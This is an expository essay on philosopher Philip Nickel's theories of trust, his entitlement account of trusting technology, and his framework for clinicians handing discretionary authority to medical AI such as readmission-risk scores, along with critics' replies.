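# Philip Nickel on Trust, Medical AI and Moral Change in Health Care

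## Trust, reliance and Nickel's early answers

Philip J. Nickel is associate professor of philosophy and ethics at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands and writes mainly on trust, consent and biomedical ethics. Nickel received a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2002. The dissertation, summarised on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, was about moral testimony, or whether people may take someone else's word on a moral question as they do on other matters. From 2003 to 2008, Nickel taught philosophy and biological sciences at the University of California, Irvine, according to Eindhoven's profile page *Philip Nickel*. Nickel moved to Eindhoven as an assistant professor in December 2008, according to an interview published by the university (Eindhoven University of Technology, 2009). Nickel's later work includes an account of trust in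 medical AI and, within the Dutch research programme Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), studies of how new technology unsettles moral norms.

On PhilPeople, Nickel says his guiding question is when we have reason to trust the technology we rely on, especially when we are vulnerable and know little. The question presupposes that trusting a thing differs from relying on it, and many philosophers of trust deny that anyone can trust a thing at all.

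### What trust adds to reliance

Suppose a traveller has to catch an early flight. She can drive to the airport in her old car or accept a colleague's offer of a lift. Either way, catching the flight depends on something outside her control. She will be annoyed if the car fails to start, but if the colleague stays in bed, she will feel let down by him and think he owes her an apology. Most philosophers would say that she relied on the car and trusted the colleague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes this difference in its first approximation of trust, as an attitude that leaves a person open to betrayal.

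They disagree about where the difference comes from. Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s made trust a subject for moral philosophy, attributed it to goodwill, since the traveller counts on her colleague's goodwill towards her as well as his competence. In 1996, Karen Jones developed this idea by describing trust as a feeling of optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence. She applied it to machines in a passage quoted in Nickel's *Trust in Technological Systems* (2011): "my old car is reliable rather than trustworthy." On this view, only things with wills can be objects of trust.

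Richard Holton had objected that counting on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster counts on the victim's goodwill but hardly trusts the victim. Holton looked instead at how people react when someone they rely on lets them down. In his example, a student in a class exercise lets himself fall, relying on his classmates to catch him. The sign that he trusts them is that he would feel betrayed if they let him drop. Katherine Hawley, writing in 2014, started from distrust. We do not distrust everyone we decline to rely on, so distrust must involve more than not relying on someone. She argued that to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and to rely on them to meet it, while to distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it.

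The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust without these moral notions. On his account, I trust you when I think that your interests encapsulate mine, so that you have your own reasons to look after my concerns. You may want our relationship to continue, be fond of me, or have a reputation to protect. Hardin's view belongs to a tradition that runs from Thomas Hobbes to the sociologist James Coleman and treats trust as something close to a bet on another person's behaviour. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, credit that tradition with explaining why trust is harder to justify when more is at stake. For example, when the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government must decide whether to let a new member in, the more she stands to lose, the harder it is to justify trusting him. But Nickel and Vaesen also point out that detailed risk assessment tends to displace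 trust. A client who investigates a dredging company's whole record, takes out insurance and monitors every stage of the job has less need to trust the company. That would be a strange result if trust were itself only a risk assessment.

Philosophers usually contrast trust with "mere reliance", but Nickel points out in a footnote to the 2011 chapter that reliance is a way of acting, while trust is an attitude. The traveller relies on whatever she ends up travelling in, regardless of what she thinks of it. Nickel instead compares trust with what he calls a judgment of reliability, the belief that something is likely enough to perform that it is worth counting on. This belief is a purely predictive expectation, about what will happen. Trust adds a normative expectation, about what ought to happen. The distinction changes what a sceptic about trust in machines has to show. Since everyone agrees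 that we rely on machines, the sceptic has to show that our attitude towards them never goes beyond prediction.

### Trust as the ascription of an obligation

Nickel's first answer to the question of what trust adds to reliance came in *Trust and Obligation-Ascription* (2007), which defends the view that trust is a moral attitude. Its central claim, the Obligation-Ascription Thesis, is that if E trusts F to do X, then E ascribes to F an obligation to do X. This means that E regards doing X as a requirement on F and would find blame appropriate if F failed. The converse does not hold, since a lender can think that a debtor ought to pay without trusting the debtor to do it.

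An obvious objection is that people with no interest in morality seem able to trust one another. Nickel replies by distinguishing the attitude of trust (what a person thinks in trusting) from its ground (the person's reasons for thinking it). For example, two smugglers who care nothing for right and wrong may each hold the other to their bargain, and be ready to blame him for breaking it, simply because bargains are profitable. Their attitude has moral content, although their reasons for it are not moral. The thesis therefore restricts what a trusting person must think of the other, but not the reasons for thinking it.

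In the 2009 interview with Eindhoven University of Technology, Nickel said that trusting people or organisations means both betting on them and morally expecting them to do well.

In *Trust and Testimony*, Nickel (2012) uses the thesis to dispute Paul Faulkner's account of trust. Faulkner holds that a trusting person expects the other to notice the reliance and to be moved by it. Nickel calls this feature dependence-responsiveness and answers with cases where it is missing. Professor Zorn writes long comments on student essays, though everyone knows that almost no student reads them. Sam, who has never spoken to Zorn, thinks that professors should write such comments, expects them from her, and would resent getting an essay back without any. He cannot sensibly think that Zorn writes them because he is relying on her, since she has little reason to think he will read them, and yet he seems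 to trust her. Nickel then returns to Holton's example of the falling student. The student need not believe that his classmates will catch him because they see him depending on them. He may just think that people ought to catch someone who is falling, and that is enough to make resentment appropriate if they step aside.

Resenting Zorn makes sense because Zorn is a person. Nobody can coherently assign an obligation to a bridge and blame it for collapsing, so the 2007 thesis, read strictly, does not support speaking of trust in technology.

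### Can technology be trustworthy?

Nickel took up that problem with the philosophers of technology Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes. Their paper *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* (2010) sorts existing theories of trust by what they would imply for artifacts. Pure rational-choice accounts treat trust as a calculation about whether relying on something will be beneficial. These accounts apply easily to machines, but they make trust no different in principle from a judgment of reliability. Calling a pump trustworthy would add nothing to an engineer's statement that it will probably run for so many hours under given conditions. Accounts that the three call motivation-attributing credit the trustworthy party with a particular motive, such as goodwill. On these accounts "trustworthy" means more than "reliable", but most artifacts plainly have no motives.

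Nickel, Franssen and Kroes conclude that the motivation-attributing concept of trustworthiness does not apply straightforwardly even to the two kinds of technology where it looks most promising. One is the intelligent system that interacts with its users and can adjust to what they do, which makes it look a little like a partner with aims. The other is the complex socio-technical system, such as air traffic control, in which equipment and rules work together with human operators who have real motives. Any notion of trustworthiness that did fit technology would have to differ greatly from the one we use for people.

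The verdict is negative but not final. It rests on motives rather than performance, so the great improvement in AI systems since 2010 does not overturn it by itself. Overturning it would require showing that the newer systems have the right kind of motives, or that trust does not need them. Nickel's own work already partly supported the second option. We can think that Zorn ought to write comments without assuming anything about why she writes them. An account based on normative expectations can therefore require more than prediction without attributing a motive, and the paper's two headings leave room for such an account. A year later, Nickel accepted that the burden of proof lay with those who believe in trust in technology, and tried to meet it with the "entitlement account".

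### Judging theories by what they explain

In *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Nickel (2017) asks how to choose between these theories. Philosophers had mostly tested them against intuitions about cases. Nickel develops a suggestion of Hardin's and proposes also testing how well they explain cooperation.

The opening example is a version of the Trust Game, a standard experiment in economics. If Francesca gives George $20, he can turn it into $80, which she could not do alone. He can then return some of the money or none. Francesca gives him the money because she guesses that he sees her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. A social scientist studying cooperation has no reason to deny that this is trust, but most philosophers would deny it because they hold what Nickel calls restrictive views, on which reliance counts as trust only when it involves certain motives and reasons. On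 Coleman's unrestrictive view, any disposition to rely on another person for the sake of substantial needs or interests counts as trust.

According to Nickel's test, the Explanatory Constraint, trust should arise from the central concerns or interests of the people involved and should help explain how cooperative practices and institutions begin and continue. A concept of trust that did neither could hardly be as important to social life as everyone claims trust is.

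Nickel applies the test to a first encounter between strangers, the French explorer La Salle's arrival at an Illinois settlement. La Salle's men landed with guns in hand. Two Illinois chiefs came forward with a calumet (peace pipe), La Salle displayed another, and soon the French were sitting in the camp and being fed. A restrictive theorist can say that this was not trust because both sides acted too strategically. But then trust does not help explain any cooperation that followed, and the restriction seems to serve no purpose, because cooperation seems to grow in the same way whether or not the parties believe in each other's goodwill. If the theorist instead says that it was trust, they must hold that armed strangers were optimistic about each other's goodwill, though there is little evidence that they were and neither side had good reason to be.

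The example works better as a thought experiment than as history. Nickel takes it from Francis Parkman, who wrote about two centuries after the event, and Parkman's narrative cannot establish what the Illinois thought of their visitors. The dilemma still holds, because it requires only that some wary parties who share few norms start to cooperate.

Nickel does not side with Coleman. Some psychologists separate trust from confidence, which is reliance based on a track record or other solid information. The distinction matters because new forms of cooperation usually begin without a track record. A restrictive view can therefore pass the test if it captures this difference, does not require too much of the trusting person, and explains how trust produces cooperation. Baier's view does fairly well because it traces all later trust to infants' trust in their parents, a disposition that exists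 before any institution. But Nickel objects that optimism by itself only inclines people to rely on others, and that people also rely on one another without it.

Faulkner's view does better, which is a little surprising given the 2012 argument. If Britta names Leif as a reference on a job application, she gives him a reason to come through for her, and signals and reputations strengthen the effect. So trust can help create the reliability it depends on. Nickel still denies that trust always involves this expectation, and adds that the view succeeds only if it also allows strategic motives, such as fear of sanctions or the cunning that Francesca sees in George.

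Nickel also acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive. Medical scientists may settle what counts as arthritis, but no single discipline has that authority over trust, which is a political concept as well as a scientific one. Explanatory power is one consideration among several. Michael Pope later took a similar position in his dissertation *The Conditions of Trust* (2024), accepting many forms of trust and uniting them by their function in cooperative practices.

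Nickel thinks this sympathy for undemanding accounts fits his 2007 thesis, although he lists the moral-expectation view among the restrictive ones. In 2017 he still favours the theory that a trusting person normatively expects the other to perform. He argues that it meets the constraint because holding others to norms is one of the basic ways in which people get each other to cooperate. When such expectations fail, people respond by setting up sanctions and institutions. The old distinction between attitude and ground also helps to reconcile the two positions. In 2017 Nickel wants minimal restrictions on motives, and his 2007 thesis places hardly any on the motives for trusting.

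Francesca, as Nickel describes her, predicts what George will do and does not seem to think that he owes her anything, so by the 2007 thesis she does not trust him. The Illinois case is harder. Nickel includes moral expectations among the attitudes that it would be implausible to find in such an encounter. Later in the same paper, he suggests that either side could, in a certain sense, have felt betrayed by a sudden attack, and wonders in a footnote whether that feeling must imply moral blame. The answer matters for the 2007 thesis because it explains obligation partly through blame. If the feeling does imply blame, the thesis covers first encounters and passes the test; otherwise, Nickel has to choose between the strict form of the thesis and the explanatory ambition.

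Nickel's 2017 wording suggests that he quietly loosened his account of trust, from ascribing an obligation to applying a norm. With that change the two papers fit together reasonably well, though Francesca's case still falls outside the account, and Nickel seems content with that. In *Trust in engineering* (2021), he contrasts trust with "strategic reliance", which is purely pragmatic and involves no thought of what the other party ought to do. He also remarks that how one theorises trust depends on what one wants to explain.

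## Nickel's account of trust in technology and medical AI

People may be able to trust machines if trusting something requires thinking only that it ought to perform, not that it has an obligation to. Nickel developed this possibility in *Trust in Technological Systems*, written in 2011 and published in 2013.

### Anger at a machine

On the entitlement account, someone who trusts an artifact is willing to stake something of value on its performance, and holds both that the performance is worth relying on and that she is entitled to rely on it. The sense of entitlement makes trust more than a judgment of reliability. A sceptic will say that nobody really has such expectations of machines.

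Nickel argues that people have normative expectations of technology, starting from how they react to breakdowns. When a computer will not print the last chapter of a dissertation, its owner may well get angry at the computer rather than at herself or the manufacturer. Her anger makes sense if she thought the computer was supposed to print. If she had thought only that it probably would, she would have reason to revise her estimate, and perhaps to wonder what went wrong, but no reason to be angry, since likely things sometimes fail to happen.

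Not every disappointment works this way. In an example Nickel takes from Kroes, someone who bets on heads has no good reason to be angry at the coin when it lands tails. If a vending machine rejects the same coin, frustration with the coin is reasonable, because coins are for paying for things. The person relies on the coin and loses out in both cases, but only the vending machine case involves the coin failing to do something it was supposed to do.

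The coin cases support Nickel's argument better than the mere fact that people get angry at things. People also get angry at things that were never supposed to do anything for them, such as a low branch. A psychological survey that Nickel cites describes infants getting angry as they try to master their physical surroundings, presumably before they have much idea what things are for. Anger alone therefore does not show a sense of entitlement. But the coin cases are about when anger is reasonable, and that does seem to depend on what the thing is for. Nickel claims only that people have this attitude of entitlement, not that it is ultimately legitimate. Similarly, philosophers who think nobody deserves blame because nobody has free will do not deny that people blame one another.

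For Franssen, being entitled to expect a car to start meant either having good grounds to predict that it would or having a claim against the manufacturer or dealer. Nickel thinks it means neither, and borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents adopted the convention that the original caller would ring back. The other person was entitled to rely on this and might be irritated if no call came, although the caller had no duty to ring. With an artifact, the entitlement usually rests on its function. Its failure may also justify a complaint against the designer, but that is a further claim. Someone can therefore expect something of a machine without blaming it, which the 2007 thesis did not allow.

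Nickel argues that a driver who trusts her Honda to start trusts the car itself and not, as one might object, the Honda Motor Company. He uses the principle that a person can trust something to perform in a certain way only if that person, or someone they care about, could rely on it to perform in that way. When the driver turns the key, she relies on the ignition firing. The company's employees built a car with a working ignition, but they do not fire it each morning, and she does not rely on them to. By the principle, she does not trust them to do it either.

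### Giving people reasons to trust

People can't check every machine they use, so Nickel thinks they are entitled by default to rely on technology when they have no particular reason to doubt it. But he thinks they are better off with reasons to rely on it, and that the people who design, make and deploy technology sometimes have a duty to provide those reasons. He made this case about medicine in a separate 2011 paper on computer systems that give patients a diagnosis, advice or even treatment without a clinician in between.

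Suppose Betty is unconscious and Al must decide whether she should have an operation. If he makes the correct choice by flipping a coin, he has not acted well, because he did not choose for the right reasons. To act well he needs information, and the people offering the treatment often have it. Nickel concludes that they have a moral reason to provide it. A maker of fruit juicers may have only a weak duty of this kind, but health care providers must benefit patients as well as avoid harming them. Nickel holds makers of medical software to the same standard. A manufacturer would probably dispute that standard, since it extends a doctor's duties to a company that has never met the patient.

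The evidence can take forms other than statistics, which many patients find hard to use. Nickel mentions a Dutch telephone test for depression whose website carried the logo of the VU Medical Center, a major academic hospital. The logo showed patients at a glance that the hospital was staking its reputation on the test. Assurances inside the system are weaker evidence, because they are only as reliable as the system. Nickel admits that even a respected institution's backing may prove little when a whole sector deserves suspicion, as when major banks treated dubious financial products as legitimate.

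In the 2013 chapter, Nickel gives two arguments that users need good reasons for trusting a technology even when it is in fact trustworthy. The first is Plato's. In the *Meno*, a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who can justify the belief, but people easily lose beliefs they hold without good reasons. For example, someone who joins a social networking site because her friends have had no trouble with it may stop trusting it when a friend's private details leak, even if the leak was the friend's own fault. She might have hesitated to do so if she had known that an independent body checks the site's privacy standards. The second argument is that respect for people requires letting them make important decisions with relevant information, rather than bypassing their judgment.

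The appeal to respect better supports a duty to provide sound evidence rather than whatever persuades, because it rules out manipulation. The appeal to stability would not do so by itself, since clever marketing can also produce lasting trust.

In *Sound Trust and the Ethics of Telecare*, Voerman and Nickel (2016) applied these ideas to web services that monitor and coach patients at home. In a hospital, patients can rely on their doctor to notice when a test or device is not working properly. At home they deal directly with another company's software, which the doctor may not fully understand or supervise. Voerman and Nickel call trust sound when a patient has good reasons for her expectations and holds them because of those reasons. For example, a patient may expect the service to notify her when she needs to act. A promise on the website can make this trust sound only if she has read it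 and there is evidence to support it.

One suggestion is that doctors vouch for a service, but this helps only if their own reputations are at stake. If they leave the provider to take the blame when the service fails, their recommendations stop being a sign of reliability.

### Handing over a question

In telecare the doctor moves into the background, but in Nickel's 2022 account of medical AI, the doctor must decide whether to trust. One example is software that uses electronic health records to estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A doctor who once used a small range of data and her own observations to decide which frail patients needed extra care now goes largely by a colour-coded risk score.

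The entitlement account partly fits her attitude, since she thinks the score is worth relying on and that the software is supposed to get it right. But it fits her attitude to the hospital lift in the same way, and by 2021 Nickel seems less sure that such an attitude is enough for trust. In *Trust in engineering*, he says that trust arguably has no distinctive explanatory role when someone drives over a bridge, though a footnote refers to his earlier argument. He thinks automation is different because people also judge it by whether it represents things correctly and draws the right inferences.

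In 2022 he made the difference more precise. On this account, a user trusts an AI application when her predictive and normative expectations about its performance in context dispose her to give it discretionary authority over questions of practical importance. Nobody can give a bridge this authority, because a bridge does not settle questions. The idea of discretion comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who said that we need it where principles formulated beforehand do not determine the answer, even if we can identify the factors to weigh. Deciding which patients should get a follow-up visit often requires discretion, because guidelines and test results narrow the choice but do not settle it.

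Nickel defends the account partly by examining how AI practitioners, who design and deploy AI applications, try to win trust. In 2018, Siau and Wang advised programmers and managers that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet helps people to trust it at first. Nickel argues that practitioners who invite trust take on moral commitments, and that a purely predictive notion of trust does not explain these commitments well. He also argues, against critics such as Mark Ryan, that clinicians can reasonably have the kind of trust his account describes without imagining that the software has feelings or a conscience. This argument shows at most that such trust would be reasonable, and leaves open how many doctors have it.

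Nickel's definition requires both the authority and the expectations. A doctor who follows the score merely because she has no other good option gives the software authority but does not trust it. Nickel says that a colleague who thinks the software does its job well but gives it no authority, perhaps because he has an equally good method of his own, does not trust it either. This is harder to accept, because the definition requires only a disposition to hand over the question, and the colleague might well hand it over if his own method became unavailable.

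Nickel had already discussed reliance without choice in the 2013 chapter. An article on electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates suggested that the clearest sign of voters' trust might be that nobody had asked for a recount. But only the several thousand citizens whom the rulers' courts had appointed could vote, and the others could hardly avoid the system without leaving the country. Nickel replied that people may put up with a system they consider risky, and that it is better to ask whether they would choose it if they could. Hospital managers should be equally careful about treating doctors' use of a score as a sign that they trust it.

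Nickel thinks that when a doctor trusts the software with a question, AI practitioners acquire a moral obligation to her. They must make sure that the software answers the question without undercutting values such as fairness and well-being. They owe this to the doctor because she transferred her own authority. Nickel describes the software as the object of the obligation but not its bearer, because software cannot have duties. Anyone who introduces new medical technology has general duties of care, but this obligation comes from a particular person's act of trust.

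### Trusting people through the software

Nickel leaves open whether trust in the software is really trust in the practitioners. He sketches a reductive view, on which we can restate the moral content of trust in an AI application as trust in the people and institutions behind it. On this view, trust in AI can still exist and explain things.

One difficulty is that the doctor has probably never met these people and could not name them. Nickel compares her to someone quarantined at home who receives many parcels without ever seeing who brings them. The recipient may come to trust whoever delivers the parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several.

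The Honda argument is a more serious problem. The doctor relies on the score, and no practitioner calculates it for her. Practitioners can be good and their software bad, or the reverse, so approving of the score is different from approving of them. In the 2021 chapter, Nickel described engineers as "standing behind" artifacts, so that users trust them indirectly. This fits how people react to disasters. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, people distrusted its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and engineers in general. But Nickel did not think this indirect trust could explain trust in automation on its own. Users do not rely on engineers for the particular performance they need, and engineers stand behind bannisters just as they stand behind robots.

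In Nickel's 2022 version of the reductive view, the doctor's trust therefore has two objects. She directs her expectations about the score at the software, and she trusts the practitioners through it, much as a listener may judge a composer from the music without knowing the composer's name.

Whether this answers the Honda argument depends on what she trusts the practitioners to do. By Nickel's principle, she cannot trust them to work out a particular patient's risk, because she cannot rely on them to do it. But she can rely on them to have tested the software on patients like hers and to correct or withdraw it if it goes wrong, so she can trust them to do that.

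The reductive view therefore still holds, but in a limited form. It explains who owes what to whom and whom the doctor may blame, but her expectation that the score will be right is still an expectation about the software. If careful practitioners have met all their obligations and the score is wrong anyway, she may reasonably be frustrated with the software without having a complaint against anyone. Nickel still needs the entitlement account because it describes this reaction.

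### Four questions about a readmission score

Nickel proposes four questions for judging whether trust in a particular application is well placed. The first is which task the doctor is handing over. Software that accurately estimates a patient's chance of readmission may be no use for deciding which intervention would do most to prevent it, since the patients at highest risk are not always the ones whom extra care would help most.

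She then needs good reasons for handing the question over to the software. It may make fewer mistakes than she does, and Nickel agrees with Durán and Jongsma that this can be a good reason even if she cannot see how it works. He also accepts pragmatic reasons, such as lower costs, more consistent decisions across a ward, or easier research into which interventions work.

Nickel also asks whether these reasons are available to the doctor herself. She may learn them from training, from the hospital's technology coordinator or from the interface. A percentage suggests that the software compares the patient's record with those of similar patients, while labels such as "high" and "moderate" suggest that the rating also reflects practical considerations. Explanations of individual scores can help sustain her trust, but Nickel warns against confusing them with the reasons for giving the software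 authority. She may have those reasons before she sees any scores.

Sometimes the software has a use that the doctor does not know about. If managers also use it to compare doctors' performance, and she would not endorse this, her trust is unsound in the sense of the telecare paper. Nickel had suggested a related test in 2021. One condition for warranted trust in an automated system is that the user, if she knew the reasons that influence the system and thought them over, would accept them from the standpoint of her own interests. His example is a recruiter who cares about diversity and uses software that ignores applicants' sex and age. If she thinks diversity requires affirmative action, the software works against her values even when it works as designed.

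The remaining question is whether the software's authority is properly limited. Nickel discusses three ways in which it can spread too far:

- Function creep is the use of data or software for a purpose other than the original one. For example, a hospital may introduce the readmission score to improve a department's results and later use it to evaluate individual employees.
- Automation bias is the tendency to trust automation too much, even when one's own judgment should raise doubts. A doctor may treat the score as a starting point and adjust it too little, although she can see that the patient is unusually frail.
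- Deskilling is the loss of skills through lack of practice. After years of following the score, a doctor may no longer be able to judge the risk without it. If she cannot tell why the software gave a score, she will also find it harder to learn from mistakes.

Letting doctors override the score does not fully solve these problems, because the score can still influence what they and their colleagues consider a reasonable decision.

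Nickel wants clinicians to think critically about these limits, but automation bias is a failure of critical thinking, and a doctor who has lost a skill is badly placed to notice. Much of the work of guarding against these problems therefore falls to the practitioners, whom Nickel holds responsible for software that invites trust. Responsibility for function creep is harder to assign, because the managers who decide to evaluate staff with the score may have had no part in designing or deploying it, and it is not clear that the practitioners' obligation extends to them.

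### Devices that try to change their users

The doctor on the ward makes decisions about other people, and has training and colleagues to help her. A fitness monitor is meant to influence the behaviour of its wearer, who may have neither. Nickel and Spahn had suggested in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology* that such persuasive technology requires a more richly normative trust than other technology does, perhaps even one that treats the device a little like a person. They also distinguished trust in the technology from trust in the people who design, produce and deploy it.

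Nickel returned to these devices in *Transparency and trust in behaviour change technologies*, a 2025 book chapter. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, he asks whether casual talk of trusting them corresponds to a genuine and scientifically interesting concept of trust, and considers three arguments that it does. One is that the concept helps explain why and how people rely on the devices, which is close to the test he proposed for theories of trust in 2017.

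The chapter extends Nickel's question about trust in technology to people who have no professional authority to hand over. The wearer of a fitness monitor can let it guide only decisions about her own life, such as whether to go for a run. If she can trust it in the same sense as the doctor trusts the readmission score, the discretion involved must include people's ordinary freedom to make decisions about their own lives as well as professional discretion.

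## Disputes over trusting medical AI and the term "trustworthy AI"

Nickel's *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (2022) was partly an answer to philosophers who had argued that nobody can trust medical software and that talking as if we could is harmful. The dispute has since spread to generative AI, how researchers measure trust, and the wording of European policy.

### Can software be an object of trust?

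Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI cannot be trusted on any serious theory of trust. Some theories require the trusted party to have feelings such as goodwill, and others require someone whom we can hold responsible. AI has no feelings and cannot be held responsible for what it does. It does satisfy theories that require only a well-founded prediction, but Ryan thinks these theories describe reliance rather than trust. He also objects that treating software as a responsible party draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

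Joshua Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion about medicine. He compares a burglar, who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine, with a patient who relies on the doctor who has supported him through a painful illness for 15 years. Only the patient's reliance is also trust. On one of the theories Hatherley considers, trusting a doctor places the doctor under an obligation, and a doctor who neglects it is to blame. When software misses a fatal disease, we look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. Hatherley concludes that we can rely on an AI, as we rely on the sun to rise in the east, but cannot trust it.

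Nickel can accept much of this, since he agrees that software has no obligations and that the responsibility falls on people. But he thinks a doctor can hold that a discharge tool ought to predict readmissions decently, simply because that is what the tool is for. His case depends on the tool having a purpose, which the sun in Hatherley's comparison lacks. Nickel also points out that philosophers already accept trust in animals and institutions, and infants' trust in their parents, and that no single set of conditions fits them all. Hatherley sets trust in institutions aside in a footnote. Nickel's reductive view, on which doctors trust the people behind the software, is close to what that footnote excludes.

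How people think about AI is a separate question, and psychologists have some evidence on it. In their review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a study whose participants found it natural to say they trust an AI, but not to say they trust the moon. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust (whether a system works) from moral trust (whether it seems ethical and sincere). Both contribute to overall trust, in proportions that depend on the system. In a study of 20 AI systems, performance was a better indicator than morality of trust in Google Maps, but the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones.

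These findings count against the idea that people only ever predict what AI will do, but they support Nickel less than they seem to. The doctor in his account expects the software to do its job, which assumes much less about the software than finding it sincere does. If many users do find software sincere, Ryan's complaint about anthropomorphism applies to them, even if Nickel is right that clinicians could trust AI without making that mistake.

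Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that we trust objects such as cars and parachutes but denies that generative AI deserves trust. The first of his argument's two parts concerns trust in an informant. Suppose a creationist teaches evolution because her job requires it, and teaches it well. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it. A trustworthy informant must therefore present what she believes to be true. Pritchard thinks generative AI imitates human reasoning without understanding its own output, so it has no beliefs to present.

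The second part concerns trust in objects, which Pritchard thinks requires safety as well as reliability. An outcome is safe when it could not easily have failed to happen. Nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99 times out of 100 but comes close to failing every time. Similarly, someone who believes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but does not know it until they read the result in a good newspaper. Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the parachute. It is usually accurate, but it also produces made-up facts and sources in ways that are hard to predict, and retracts them as soon as a user objects. Users can still gain knowledge from it by checking its answers, but not by merely trusting it.

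Pritchard does not discuss Nickel and limits his claim to generative AI, but the lottery example also applies to a readmission score. A doctor who infers from a low score that her patient will stay out of hospital is probably right, but like the ticket holder, she does not know it. However, the score gives her only a probability, and she needs that probability to be sound. She also has to choose between the score and her own judgment, which may be no safer. Nickel's reason for handing the question over to the software is that it makes fewer mistakes than she does. That comparison still holds even if neither method gives her knowledge.

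Pritchard's argument is more troubling for a chatbot that answers clinical questions in free text, because a doctor may not know how often it goes wrong on questions like hers. Systems differ in how fragile their answers are, and the fragility of each has to be tested. Part of Pritchard's evidence is a 2019 study of image recognition, which is old for this purpose, and he accepts that developers could make later systems trustworthy as objects by removing the fragility.

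### What a thinner notion can explain

Nickel concedes that his view requires a broader idea of trust. A critic may wonder why he does not then drop the normative part altogether, as Ferrario, Loi and Viganò proposed with a notion they call simple trust. On their account, after enough trials, a physician has formed beliefs about how well a system performs and what kinds of error it makes. If she then relies on it without making an effort to update those beliefs, she trusts it, even if she does not think that the system ought to do anything.

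In *Data over dialogue* (2025), Hatherley argues that simple trust is still mere reliance. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish the two by how much the physician monitors the system, but Hatherley replies that they never justify drawing the line there. Nickel instead objects that simple trust is an attitude of the physician towards herself, a decision that she no longer needs to check the system. On this view, she has only herself to blame if it turns out badly, which seems wrong if a company designed the interface to make her stop checking.

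Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism is thin in another way, because it concerns when a doctor is justified in using a system whose workings she cannot see. For her use to be justified, experts must have verified and validated the system's results, it must work reliably under varied conditions, and similar systems should have a good history. Nickel uses this account as one of his reasons for giving software authority. But a justified belief that the software works does not determine what its makers owe the doctor if it stops working.

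Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, has since made simple trust a matter of degree. The paper, which appeared online in December 2025, starts from the idea that people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate (they follow the system when it is right and themselves when it is wrong), efficient, and calibrated to what the system can do. The degree of trust is a measure of how efficient the reliance is. All reliance involves some trust, and two things determine how much. Other things being equal, trust falls as the user devotes more resources to monitoring, and it rises with the gain the user expects, which depends partly on confidence that the system will succeed.

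Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors on their rounds for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface. He relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but trusts it less. Even if the hospital makes everyone do certain checks, Bob's trust can still grow, because he can become more confident while checking just as much.

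The advantage of this account is that researchers can test it, for example by adding an explanation module to a diagnostic system and observing whether doctors start checking its output less without making more mistakes. Ferrario admits that nobody has systematically validated the quantitative model, and that it still needs a better account of how users form their confidence.

Nickel thinks a theory of trust should explain the commitments practitioners take on when they invite trust, and Ferrario's measure does not explain why they owe Bob anything. A defender of the thin notion can answer that ordinary duties already cover these commitments. For example, a company that advertises a pump as reliable wrongs its customers if the pump is unreliable, whatever their attitude towards it.

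Nickel answers that the duty to a doctor is more specific, because she has transferred her own authority in an act of trust. But his definition of trust excludes a doctor who follows the score only because she has no alternative, and she surely has as strong a claim to a score that works as a colleague who trusts it. The duty seems to come from the invitation to hand over the question, whether or not a particular doctor accepts it out of trust. Nickel could adopt this view without losing much, since he already says that inviting trust creates commitments. He would still need a normative notion of trust to say what the practitioners are inviting. Ferrario's measure is more useful, though, for an experiment on how often doctors check a system.

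### Will patients still need to trust doctors?

Hatherley's main worry is that patients may lose a relationship of trust with their doctors that is valuable in itself, whether or not trust in AI is possible. He borrows a list of the clinician's four basic tasks: diagnosis, prognosis, choosing a treatment and identifying causes. Developers are trying to build AI that surpasses doctors at the first three. If AI stayed a tool like the stethoscope, patients would go on trusting the doctor who interprets it. But once a system is clearly more accurate, doctors are obliged to defer to it, as they would to a better-informed colleague. Patients will then depend on the system's judgment rather than the doctor's.

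Nickel replies that automation proceeds task by task, and that clinicians will take on other roles that are no less essential. One is research. Because medicine keeps changing and datasets go out of date, people will have to design and carry out the studies that keep the software accurate, and patients who consent to take part must trust the clinicians running them. The other is managing care. Nickel expects that, at least in the medium term, patients will trust AI largely because they trust the physicians who work with it. He grants that something of value might still be lost if software took over every task.

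This reply's point about research is weaker than its point about consent. Datasets go out of date, so someone or something must keep collecting data and testing models, but this doesn't show that a doctor must do it. A patient deciding whether to join a study, however, has to trust whoever is asking.

A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 further challenges the care manager example. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Unlike a readmission score, which is limited to one question that someone else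 has framed, MAI-DxO also chose what to ask next, which is a large part of the discretion Nickel describes.

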